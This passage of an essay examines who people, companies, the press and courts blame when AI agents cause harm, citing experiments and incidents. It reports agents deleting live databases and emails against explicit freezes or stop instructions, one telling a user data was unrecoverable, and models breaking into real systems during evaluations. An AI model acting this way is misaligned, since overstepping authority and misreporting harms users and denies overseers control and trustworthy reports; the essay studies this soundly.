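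The imagined human is also likely to be a better driver than most real ones. Researchers could test this by telling participants that no human could have stopped in time, which should remove most of the difference. The effect should also fade as automated cars become common. Similarly, someone reading about the PocketOS deletion may compare the agent with a careful engineer who stops to ask Crane about the credentials, and forget that engineers sometimes delete live databases too.

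Legal training does not seem to prevent this kind of double standard. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave more than 900 trial judges a description of an accident, and the judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven car in an identical accident.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

People seem to blame an AI more when they think it has a mind, but they don't need to think so to blame it. Sytsma found that people will blame even a misplaced wire. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people about incidents based on real ones, such as photo software labelling Black people as gorillas. Participants divided responsibility among four parties, on average giving 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. Those who thought the AI could plan, intend or feel gave it more and the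 company less.

That correlation can't show what causes what, so Joo next varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants read about a plain algorithm that had put hospital staff in the wrong order for vaccines or had censored important news. Others read about an AI described as a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog. The description raised the AI's fault rating from 2.36 to 3.03 out of 7. The company's rating also rose slightly, from 5.63 to 6.04, though this could have been chance.

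In a third study, with 101 people, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and participants again had to divide 100% of the blame. Giving the AI a name, intentions and a love of the guitar raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2%, while the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. This is weak evidence for Joo's warning that companies might use humanlike AI as a scapegoat. Shares had to add up to 100%, so any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. The drop in the company's share was also statistically significant only because Joo used a one-tailed test, which checks for a change only in the predicted direction.

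In Dawtry and Callan's *Hazardous machinery* (2024), people also saw more agency in a machine, and blamed it more, when the researchers called it an autonomous robot. They blamed the humans responsible for its safety just as much either way. It is fairly well established that people blame an AI more when it seems humanlike, and mock jurors' judgments also suggest this. It is much less clear that they then blame anyone else less. Whether they do may depend on the setting. Someone posting an angry comment can blame everybody at once, but a jury that has to divide fault into percentages is in much the same position as Joo's participants in the third study.

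Joo collected these data in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Today's agents converse fluently and apologise for their mistakes, so they can seem humanlike without invented details such as a dog. The PocketOS agent's written "confession" may have made it seem more like a culprit than the AIs in Joo's stories. The newer experiments with this kind of AI, including those about the bank and the therapist, did not vary how humanlike the AI seemed.

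### Owning a creation that does harm

AI agents also have makers, and people have views about makers' obligations. *The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (2026) reports seven experiments with 2,499 people. Most of the experiments are about an inventor named Eliza, who assembles a living creature, Krugon, from human body parts. While she is away, Krugon leaves the lab and comes across a dog in a pond. He either drowns the dog or saves it from drowning, depending on the version.

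Participants agreed more strongly that Eliza owned Krugon when he had killed the dog. They might have said so only because they had no other way to criticise her, so the researchers had another group rate combined statements, including one that Eliza was to blame but did not own him. People still preferred the statement that she owned him and was to blame. In the last experiment, a circus captures Krugon and makes money from him. Participants thought Eliza had a weaker claim to the profits if he had been violent, even though they were more inclined to call him hers. They seem to have thought of ownership more as responsibility for the creature than as a right to profit from it.

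People did not exaggerate how much control Eliza had over Krugon. They should have if a wish to blame her had distorted these answers, as Alicke's model would predict. When Eliza had hoped that Krugon would be peaceful, people were about equally likely to call her his owner whether he killed the dog or saved it. This result fits neither explanation well.

The effect also appeared for an invented mould and a vine, but not in a separate test with robots. The researchers suspect that people already regard robots as property, so harm can do little to make them seem more owned. The same may be true of AI agents. If so, an accident would not make people more likely to think that an agent has an owner, but they would still have to decide whether the owner is the developer that keeps the model, the deployer that runs the service or the user who pays for it. That choice could affect blame, since participants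 in the oil rig study by Gantman and colleagues blamed even the company that only owned the rig.

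## Does giving an agent access make a person the cause?

If a company gives an AI agent the password to a live database and the agent wipes the database, people can say that the agent caused the loss and the company enabled it, much as a dropped cigarette causes a fire and oxygen enables it. Both contributions pass the but-for test, since the loss wouldn't have happened if either had been missing, so that test can't distinguish causing from enabling.

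### Causing and enabling

Cheng and Novick (1992), in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, think it depends on which events people compare. To explain a forest fire, people compare the day it started with other days in the same forest. Lightning struck on that day and not on most others, so they call it a cause. Oxygen was there every day, so they treat it as an enabling condition. Cheng and Novick measure how much difference a factor makes by a contrast:

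**contrast = P(outcome when the factor is present) − P(outcome when it is absent)**

A factor is a cause if its contrast is noticeably different from zero. If the factor is present in every event under comparison, its contrast can't be calculated because there are no events without it to compare. The factor is then an enabling condition if it makes a difference in some other set of events.

Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times, always with access to the live database. In 20 runs the agent guesses instead of checking, and 10 of those runs lose data, while none of the other 980 do. The contrast for guessing is 10/20 − 0/980 = 0.5. The contrast for access can't be calculated because every run had it. A manager who looks at these runs will say that bad guesses caused the losses.

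A security engineer might look only at runs in which an agent guessed. Suppose there are 20 at this company and 20 at another, where agents can access only a test copy. (The numbers are invented.) The contrast for access is now 10/20 − 0/20 = 0.5, and guessing is the enabling condition because it happened in every run. The manager and the engineer could agree on every fact about both companies and still name different causes, because the manager takes the access for granted, while the engineer takes it for granted that agents sometimes guess.

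Other researchers distinguish causing from enabling by what the words mean. According to Sloman, Barbey and Hotaling's *A causal model theory of the meaning of cause, enable, and prevent* (2009), "A enables B" implies that B needs something like A and that B also has another cause. Granting access fits this well, since a deletion needs both the access and a command.

Beller and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Causation, Meaning, and Communication*, give more exact definitions, which they tested with animations of colliding balls. Their model checks three things about a possible cause:

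- whether the outcome would have failed to happen without it;
- whether a slight change to it would have changed exactly how or when the outcome happened;
- whether it would have been enough without the other possible causes.

"Affected" applies if the candidate cause was necessary for the outcome, was sufficient for it, or influenced exactly how it happened. "Enabled" requires necessity or sufficiency. "Caused" requires necessity or sufficiency as well as influence on exactly how the outcome happened, and it fits even better if the candidate was moving and nothing else touched the target. When ball A knocks ball B through a gate, all three words apply. If A instead knocks a box out of B's way, A enables B to go through but doesn't cause it to, because a slightly different push on the box would leave B's path unchanged.

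Granting access is like moving the box. If the company had issued the password an hour earlier, the agent would still have deleted the same data at the same moment, but a slightly different command would have changed the deletion. By these definitions, the grant enabled the loss and the command caused it. People may judge a company differently, though, because companies, unlike balls, have duties and knowledge.

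In this model, anything that caused an outcome also enabled it, whereas earlier theories treated the two words as incompatible. People still hear a contrast because they expect speakers to use the most informative word that is true. "Caused" is more informative because it fits fewer situations, so someone who hears only "enabled" concludes that "caused" would have been wrong. A customer who admits they "enabled" a deletion therefore also implies that they did not cause it.

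This defence may affect penalties too. In three experiments, Frosch, Cowley and Johnson-Laird, in *Causes, enablers, and the law*, gave 86 students short stories about wrongdoing. In one, a contractor leaves a lift shaft open, and another man, who knows there is no lift, invites David to step inside. Participants held people like the man who invited David more responsible than people like the contractor, and gave them longer prison sentences and higher damages. But that man acted knowingly, while the contractor was only careless, and participants may have been punishing that difference. If so, the result would not fully apply to an agent that guessed.

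### When the grant stands out

Cheng and Novick borrow an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, in which a factory takes special precautions to keep oxygen out of part of its process. If a fire breaks out there, it is natural to call the oxygen the cause rather than a background condition. Similarly, if a company forbids agents to have access to a live database, it is natural to call that access the cause of harm an agent does with it. Icard and colleagues' formula gives a consistent result, since a policy against granting access raises the grantor's score.

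The grantor can also seem more of a cause if they foresaw the harm. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments, with 480 people in each, on how one party's influence over another changes judgments of both. In one of their six stories, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a nut, which lands in a cup of coffee. A businessman jumps up to avoid the splash and knocks over a table, which throws a man called Cedric backwards and kills him. Each experiment changed what the tourist foresaw, wanted or did. The ratings below run from 1 to 7, combine causation, blame, moral responsibility and free will, and are averages over all six stories.

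| What changed about the tourist | Tourist's rating | Businessman's rating |
|---|---|---|
| He foresaw that the businessman would jump up | 3.63 → 4.12 | 3.92 → 4.20 |
| He wanted the businessman to jump up | 3.86 → 4.95 | 5.83 → 5.47 |
| He wanted Cedric to die | 5.13 → 6.11 | 5.44 → 4.87 |
| He drugged the businessman to make him want to kill | 5.90 → 6.50 | 5.42 → 3.63 |

(The businessman foresees Cedric's death when the tourist's foresight varies, and wants it in the other three comparisons.)

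Foresight raised the tourist's rating but did not significantly change the businessman's. Most people who give an agent access resemble this tourist, since they may foresee that the agent will run commands but don't want it to do damage. If the result carries over to AI agents, proof that a deployer foresaw trouble would raise the deployer's rating without lowering the agent's.

The businessman's rating fell only when the tourist wanted something from him, and it fell furthest when the tourist bypassed his reasoning with a drug. Even then, his rating for causation alone fell less (from 5.66 to 4.57) than his rating for blame (from 5.30 to 3.61). The tourist's rating also depended on what the businessman wanted. When the tourist wanted the businessman to jump up, people rated the tourist lower if the businessman wanted Cedric dead (4.95) than if the businessman only foresaw the death (5.43).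 That fits the bank story, in which people rated Henry lower when the AI chose the crime.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Whether a person who grants access should have expected trouble depends partly on how often agents go beyond what their users allow. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done so and developed 286 test tasks from them. Each task specifies what the user asks for, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the agent may look up a programming error on an online forum but may not post there from the user's account.

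The test environment never blocks the unauthorised action, so the agent's access is always wider than its authority. The agent can always finish the task without exceeding that authority. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but otherwise stays silent.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did at least one thing on the unauthorised list. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. A language model judged the runs. A person checked 100 of them and agreed with it in 97 about whether the agent had overstepped.

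The researchers modelled the tasks on situations where agents had already gone wrong, so this does not show that agents exceed their authority in a fifth of everyday tasks. But they counted only the actions on each task's list and stopped each run after about five minutes, so they would have missed other kinds of overstepping. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) don't give an everyday rate either, because both classify failures. In the first, 261 of 695 cases involve an agent going beyond what the user asked. The second puts actions outside the task's scope at 7.5% and consequential steps taken without asking at 4.2%.

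Still, a company that deploys agents would now find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected one to overstep. It also can't assume that an agent will be more careful when more is at stake. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised action did direct harm and in 20.8% when it did not, not a significant difference. An ordinary user has a better excuse, because few users read benchmarks and people judge causes partly by what the person actually knew.

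### A duty to watch

A person can also become a cause by failing to step in. The but-for test is even less help here than usual, because it counts everyone who could have prevented the harm as a cause, including any employee who walked past the computer and left it running. People seem to narrow this group by asking whose job it was to prevent the harm, as they did in Hitchcock and Knobe's story about the unoiled machine.

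Giving an agent access does not by itself oblige a person to watch it. A deployer takes on that duty if it promises its customers human review, and an employee takes it on if the deployer assigns them to do the reviewing. If the agent does damage while the reviewer is at lunch, people are likely to name the reviewer as a cause more readily than a colleague who had the same screen open but no duty to watch the agent.

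The duty also has to be one that a person could have carried out. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* notes that more autonomous agents work without input at each step, which gives users fewer chances to intervene before an action takes effect. Nobody could have been expected to stop the PocketOS deletion in the nine seconds it took. When harm happens that fast, people can reasonably fault the earlier decision to let the agent work alone with that much access. The duty is then to withhold that access rather than to watch the agent.

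### An order within the agent's authority

These findings suggest whom people will name as the cause of an incident, depending on what the agent could do, what it was allowed to do and who told it to do it. The answers below are predictions, because even in the closest experiment, Carro and Lagnado's bank story, Henry never gave the AI access to anything at the bank or approved a particular step.

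Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last year's log files. The agent deletes them, and they turn out to contain the only copy of a customer's records. The agent had the access and authority to delete the files, and neither the user nor the agent broke a rule, so Icard and colleagues' formula gives them equal scores.

People will probably lean towards the user, who chose the action. They rated Henry as more of a cause than the AI when he ordered the hacking. His order was a crime, but a crime isn't necessary for such an effect. The tourist who only wanted to fluster the businessman committed no crime, and his rating still rose by about a point. But the user did not know about the records, and many people may decline to name anyone as the cause, as they did when two innocent logins deleted customer information in the study by Reuter and colleagues.

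### An instruction the agent ignored

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait when it compressed the inbox's contents to fit the model's working memory. It began deleting emails. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it.

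The agent had the access it needed to delete Yue's emails, but she had explicitly withheld the authority to do so. Ignoring an instruction to wait is more unusual than connecting an email account to an assistant, so most people will probably name the agent as the cause. The instruction should also reduce the blame on Yue, because the agent's violation makes her contribution seem smaller. Someone who had connected the same inbox and only asked the agent to tidy it up would be blamed more, even if they had lost the same emails.

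Yue, however, called it a "rookie mistake". This fits the idea that granting access stands out to people who know why it was risky. Her job is to study how AI systems depart from what people want, so others may also expect more foresight from her than from most email users.

People may pay more attention to those who built the agent if the software dropped Yue's instruction to make room for more email. The deletions would then look more like a product fault than disobedience, and the missing stop button would look like another fault. The agent told Yue that it remembered the rule and had violated it, but this, like the PocketOS agent's confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletions.

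### An instruction from a stranger

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers interact with a group of agents for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to try to break them. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with an email account and unrestricted use of the command line. Its owner set it up and could change or revoke its permissions, but other people could also send it messages. Some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners. One agent, in a conflict over keeping a secret, disabled its whole email client because it had no tool for deleting emails, and it did not properly check that the secret was gone.

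If a stranger sends an agent a message intending to cause this sort of damage, and the damage follows, people should name the stranger as the cause, because the stranger acted deliberately and had no right to give the agent orders. The owner is then in much the same position as the contractor who left the lift shaft open.

The agent should also get some protection, as the businessman did when the tourist wanted Cedric to die. How much may depend on whether people think the message persuaded the agent or bypassed its judgment. If they think the agent treats any text it reads as an order, hardly weighing it, they may judge it like the drugged businessman. They may then ask why its developer built it that way.

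A stranger who asks the agent only for something modest, such as forgetting a secret, is more like Henry when he asked for money. If the agent then chooses on its own to disable the email, people should name the agent as the cause. In either case, the owner's rating should rise if the owner was told to restrict who could give the agent orders and didn't. It may also rise, with less justification, if the stranger is anonymous, because on Alicke's account people who want someone to blame and can't identify the attacker may exaggerate what the owner contributed.

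### An approval nobody read

Many agents can ask a person to approve a step before taking it. Suppose the user clicks "approve" without reading, and the command wipes a database. This approval is harder to treat as a background condition than a grant of access, because the access was there in every run, whereas the user approved this particular command and it is easy to imagine them refusing. The approval also passes Beller and Gerstenberg's stricter test for "caused", because if the user had clicked a minute later, the deletion would have happened a minute later. And because the agent asked first, it can't be blamed for acting without approval, which would have been its most obvious fault.

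People will probably name a user who approved an agent's request without reading it as the cause more readily than one who only granted access. How much more readily depends on whether they see the click as consent. Someone who hasn't read the request didn't mean to allow anything in particular, so the click may not authorize the agent to do anything. Ignorance usually makes a person seem less of a cause, but this user could have avoided it by reading a line of text. If the line only asked whether to "run script", reading it would not have helped, and people would have more reason to name the company that designed the prompt.

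The number of approval prompts also matters. Someone who approves 200 harmless steps a day and skims the next one is behaving as most people would, so the lapse may not seem abnormal, but skimming the only prompt of the week is harder to excuse. Designers who want approvals to count as evidence of consent would do better to ask rarely and describe what the command will destroy.

The closest evidence comes from Awad and Levine's study of cars with shared control, in which people blamed a machine driver less when a human was monitoring it than when another machine was. The human monitor only failed to step in, whereas a user who approves a command acts, so people may reduce their blame of an agent more for a user's approval than they reduce their blame of a car for a human monitor.

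Asking the user may also prevent less harm in practice than it does in tests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% when they did not. But the researchers had told their simulated user to refuse every unauthorised action. A real user who approves everything would authorise the harmful actions and take on more of the blame for them.

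Researchers could test these predictions by adapting the design of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the day's goals, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget. Researchers could make the day end in a loss, vary how broad the agent's permissions were and whether it asked first, and have participants rate how much the user, the agent and the developer each caused the loss.

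## How do companies and the press explain incidents?

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage in Cost Explorer, a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending. It affected one of AWS's 39 regions, in mainland China. The public learned of it only in February 2026, when the Financial Times published an account from four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon quickly replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

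### User error or AI error?

The two accounts, which GeekWire compared after Amazon's reply, overlap more than the quarrel suggests. In both, an engineer was using Kiro with wide permissions. Amazon made peer review mandatory only afterwards, so apparently nobody else had to approve the change. The accounts differ on these points:

| | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the outage | 13 hours | "Brief" |
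| What Kiro did | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| What went wrong | Engineers let the agent work without intervention | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Other incidents | A second outage involving AI tools | No second event at AWS |

The last disagreement is partly about wording. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* links a second Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer, to the incidents.

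Each explanation is based on a different norm violation. Amazon's is a breach of least privilege. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", which faults whoever let agents work unsupervised. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, says that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems at all, with or without AI, which would put the fault in Amazon's controls. Anyone who thinks that deleting a live environment is an absurd way to fix it will blame Kiro.

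Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", arguing that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. A person with too much access can cause an outage too, but that doesn't establish whether this one would have happened without Kiro. If the engineer would never have deleted the environment by hand, Kiro was a but-for cause of the outage, just as the permissions were.

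Even if the permissions were the main problem, that wouldn't make the incident "user error". An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", but Amazon did not say whether the engineer had set up that role. An engineer who didn't know how much the role allowed has much the same excuse as Crane had with his token.

Amazon developed Kiro, deployed it and employed the engineer who used it, so blaming the user still left the fault inside the company. But it protected Kiro, which Amazon also sells to AWS customers. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that users must configure which actions Kiro can take, and that by default it asks for authorization before acting. If Amazon calls a bad configuration user error when its own engineer is responsible, it can do the same when a customer is responsible.

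*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how the argument resumed in March 2026, after four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's retail website in a week. Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Fixing those systems is reasonable, but "unrelated to AI" is a poor description of what happened, because the engineer was following the AI tool's advice.

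An internal document for the meeting about these outages originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to a CNBC report that Fortune cites. The deletion may have been a correction rather than a cover-up, since Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

### A chief executive who blamed the product

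Replit, which makes a coding agent and hosts what people build with it, handled a similar incident very differently in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent and had put a code freeze in place, meaning nothing was to change. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

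Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote publicly that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", Fortune reported. He announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, improve its recovery system and add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

The first of these changes is about access. Replit's agent could reach a live database during development work, much as Kiro could reach a live environment. Amazon blamed Kiro's excessive access on user error, while Masad treated Replit's as a defect in his product. The difference is reasonable because Replit sells to people who describe what they want in ordinary language and may never have heard of a separate development database, whereas an AWS engineer should know about permissions.

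Lemkin had also given the agent an explicit order, which it disobeyed, so Masad would have had trouble persuading anyone that Lemkin was at fault. No account of the Kiro outage mentions an order that Kiro disobeyed. Lemkin was also a customer who posted about the experiment as it happened, while the AWS engineer remained anonymous.

### Three diagnoses in two months

Developers can also change their explanation of an incident as they learn more. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration in an environment that an outside partner, Irregular, had built.

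On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It also cited missing checks and monitoring, and a prompt that set no limits on where to look. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the models themselves would be inclined to behave badly. It said the models had mostly, and "arguably reasonably", treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

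A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed the operational failure but also blamed two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

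The diagnosis changed largely because the method changed. The July review relied on the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked. The later review also restarted the models partway through the incidents and altered the evidence they saw. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, it kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

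Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner's environment had been properly sealed, so it has treated the misconfiguration as a but-for cause throughout. Its judgment of the models' conduct has changed, however. In July it described them as following instructions under a false belief, and by September it described them as reckless.

News organisations did not always emphasise the same cause as Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) names the models in its headline, although Anthropic was then blaming the set-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, because one partner had built all four tests. By the time it was published, Anthropic had begun to criticise the models.

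### The nearest human

Amazon blamed the engineer, the person closest to the agent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that this is common when automated systems fail. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

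One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. They had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the trouble started. Yet less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

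Elish describes a similar pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and raised the possibility of charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Federal investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person. They also found that the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

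Elish picked these cases to illustrate an idea, and in both the human had made a mistake. The norm effect alone would therefore lead people to name the operator as the cause, even if nobody wanted to protect the technology.

Her argument about aircraft is stronger, because it explains why the operator is so often the one who broke a rule. Regulators certify that an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over when it disengages. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots mishandled the plane, which crashed into the Atlantic. Researchers have found that people are bad at taking over suddenly from a machine, and that their skills fade when they seldom use them. But the autopilot had met its standard, so under the rules only the pilots could have failed.

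Kiro's default setting, under which the agent asks for authorization unless the user decides otherwise, could have a similar effect. It may well prevent accidents, but it also lets the developer attribute almost any unwanted action to a user who approved it or changed the settings.

Elish expects moral crumple zones, in which the nearest human takes the blame, to form mainly in the first days after a widely reported accident. She infers this from an exception. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and a New York Times headline attributed the error to a "computer mistake". Technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer.

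The Kiro case fits her idea only in part, because Amazon blamed the engineer but most of the headlines blamed the AI. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* blamed Amazon's AI tools for the downtime in one line, and users and misconfigured tools in another just below it. Whom the press blames may depend a good deal on its sources. Early coverage of Three Mile Island relied on press releases from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the regulator, while in the Kiro case the Financial Times had Amazon employees who were willing to contradict the company.

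### How an investigation chooses its causes

Companies usually investigate an incident before they fix anything, and the method they use affects what they find. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight assumed that accidents result from a complicated but linear sequence of causes and effects. An investigator who follows such a manual will look for a sequence of this kind and find one, then tend to fix each part of it as a separate problem.

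Lundberg and his co-authors studied manuals, so they could not show that different methods produce different answers about the same accident. Other researchers could check this using a death in a Swedish hospital in 2010. Staff moved a heart patient to another unit for the night because beds were short, and a nurse later found her lifeless. The hospital, the health regulator and the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, an independent agency that also investigates plane crashes, each investigated the death. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) coded every cause in the three reports by how close it was to the death in time and by its level in the organisation.

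A hospital, its regulator and an independent agency each investigated the same patient's death, and researchers had expected them to reach different conclusions. The hospital took four months and wrote 14 pages, while the independent agency took 33 months and wrote 81. Yet each listed four causes, all from roughly the last six hours of the patient's life, such as a rushed handover and staff who did not know the heart monitor well enough. The regulator, which reviewed the hospital's work, added none. No report named a cause outside the hospital, such as the national shortage of beds.

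All three investigations treated the death as a departure from proper procedure. The independent agency knew of 17 earlier reports about heart monitoring in the same unit and noted that the monitor's manual was 366 pages long. It accepted the manufacturer's finding that the equipment worked as intended and concentrated on how managers controlled the staff, without asking whether anyone could use such a machine reliably on a busy night. Even professional investigators with nearly three years to work selected norm violations as causes, much as people do when they read a one-paragraph vignette about pens.

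This is one case, and the hospital's report may have influenced the later investigators, who had access to it. Still, the case gives reason for caution about two popular remedies.

PocketOS held a blameless review, and Anthropic said it was following the same approach. People who don't fear punishment are more willing to describe their mistakes, and reviewers can then ask what made those mistakes easy to make. But reviewers can stop blaming people and still name their behaviour as the cause. Wrigstad and colleagues note that the Swedish agency mostly avoided judging the staff, yet still treated their behaviour as the problem. In its July report, Anthropic approached the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, and may have erred in the opposite direction by underrating what was wrong with the models.

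The other remedy is an independent investigation, which removes the company's motive to protect its product but does not by itself provide a better method. In July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, set out what outside investigators should ask after an AI agent misbehaves and what access they might need. According to The Decoder, the questions include which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents. METR can examine transcripts from before or after the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. This should help it look beyond the last few hours before the harm. But METR needed Anthropic's agreement, whereas the Swedish agency opened its investigation on its own initiative.

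*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three types: system causes, such as dangerous training data; contextual causes, such as malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads; and "cognitive" causes, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell them apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. In the Kiro case, such records could show whether Kiro asked before deleting anything and who had set up the engineer's role. Amazon has an internal report on the outage but has not published it.

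Even a correct list of causes may not determine what gets fixed. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) studied the other considerations that shape investigators' recommendations. Amazon blamed permissions, but the one new safeguard it described was mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents. Peer review would give someone a chance to stop a bad change, which is closer to what employees told the Financial Times was missing, but it wouldn't correct a badly configured role.

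### Counting the explanations

These cases cannot show how often companies blame users or how often the press blames AI, because they include only incidents that became public. The Kiro outage became news because employees talked to a reporter, and the Replit deletion because Lemkin posted about it. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test. If a company attributes an outage to a typing error and nobody contradicts it, the case doesn't become part of the public debate about blame.

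Databases of AI incidents cover more cases, but their labels are a poor guide to causes. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) states that the models' malfunction, due to misconfigured test environments, "directly caused" the break-ins. Someone counting causes could classify this incident as AI failure or human error. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documents 44 incidents at large AI companies, but it includes only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its users' intentions, so using it to estimate how often the agent is at fault would greatly overstate the rate.

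A better study would code explanations the way Wrigstad and colleagues coded the hospital reports. Researchers would choose the incidents before reading how anyone had explained them. For each public statement, two people would independently record who was speaking, how long after the incident, and whose norm violation the speaker named. The most telling comparison would be between a company's statements about incidents with agents it sells and those with agents it only uses. If, in similar incidents, the company says "user error" much more often about its own product, it is probably protecting sales.

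## What does the law count as the cause?

A company can call an outage "user error" in a press release, but if a victim sues, a judge or jury decides what caused the harm. Suppose one of the car rental businesses that lost its Saturday bookings sues PocketOS for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The business must show that PocketOS owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused its loss. (In practice the contract between them might decide the case, and many American courts don't award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.)

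Lawyers divide the causal question into two steps. The first is cause in fact, which courts usually settle with the but-for test. If PocketOS had kept the token out of the agent's reach, the bookings would have been safe, so leaving it within reach was a cause in fact. The second step is proximate cause, which requires the breach to be close enough to the harm to justify liability. Courts need this step because the but-for test counts too many things as causes. *Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) gives the example of a murder by poison. The victim would be alive if a doctor had not delivered the murderer as a baby, but no court would hold the doctor liable.

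Lawyers call a later event a superseding cause if it breaks the chain between a breach and the harm. The usual test is whether the event was foreseeable. Someone who carelessly starts a fire remains liable if an ordinary wind spreads it. Human acts are harder to classify. In *Carter v. Towne*, the gunpowder case, the court cleared the seller because the women had been negligent. But in *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928), a shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old and refused to take it back, so the boy's mother hid it. Six months later the boy found it, and a stray shot blinded a younger child in one eye. The court held the seller liable even though the mother had not hidden the rifle well.

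### Common sense in court

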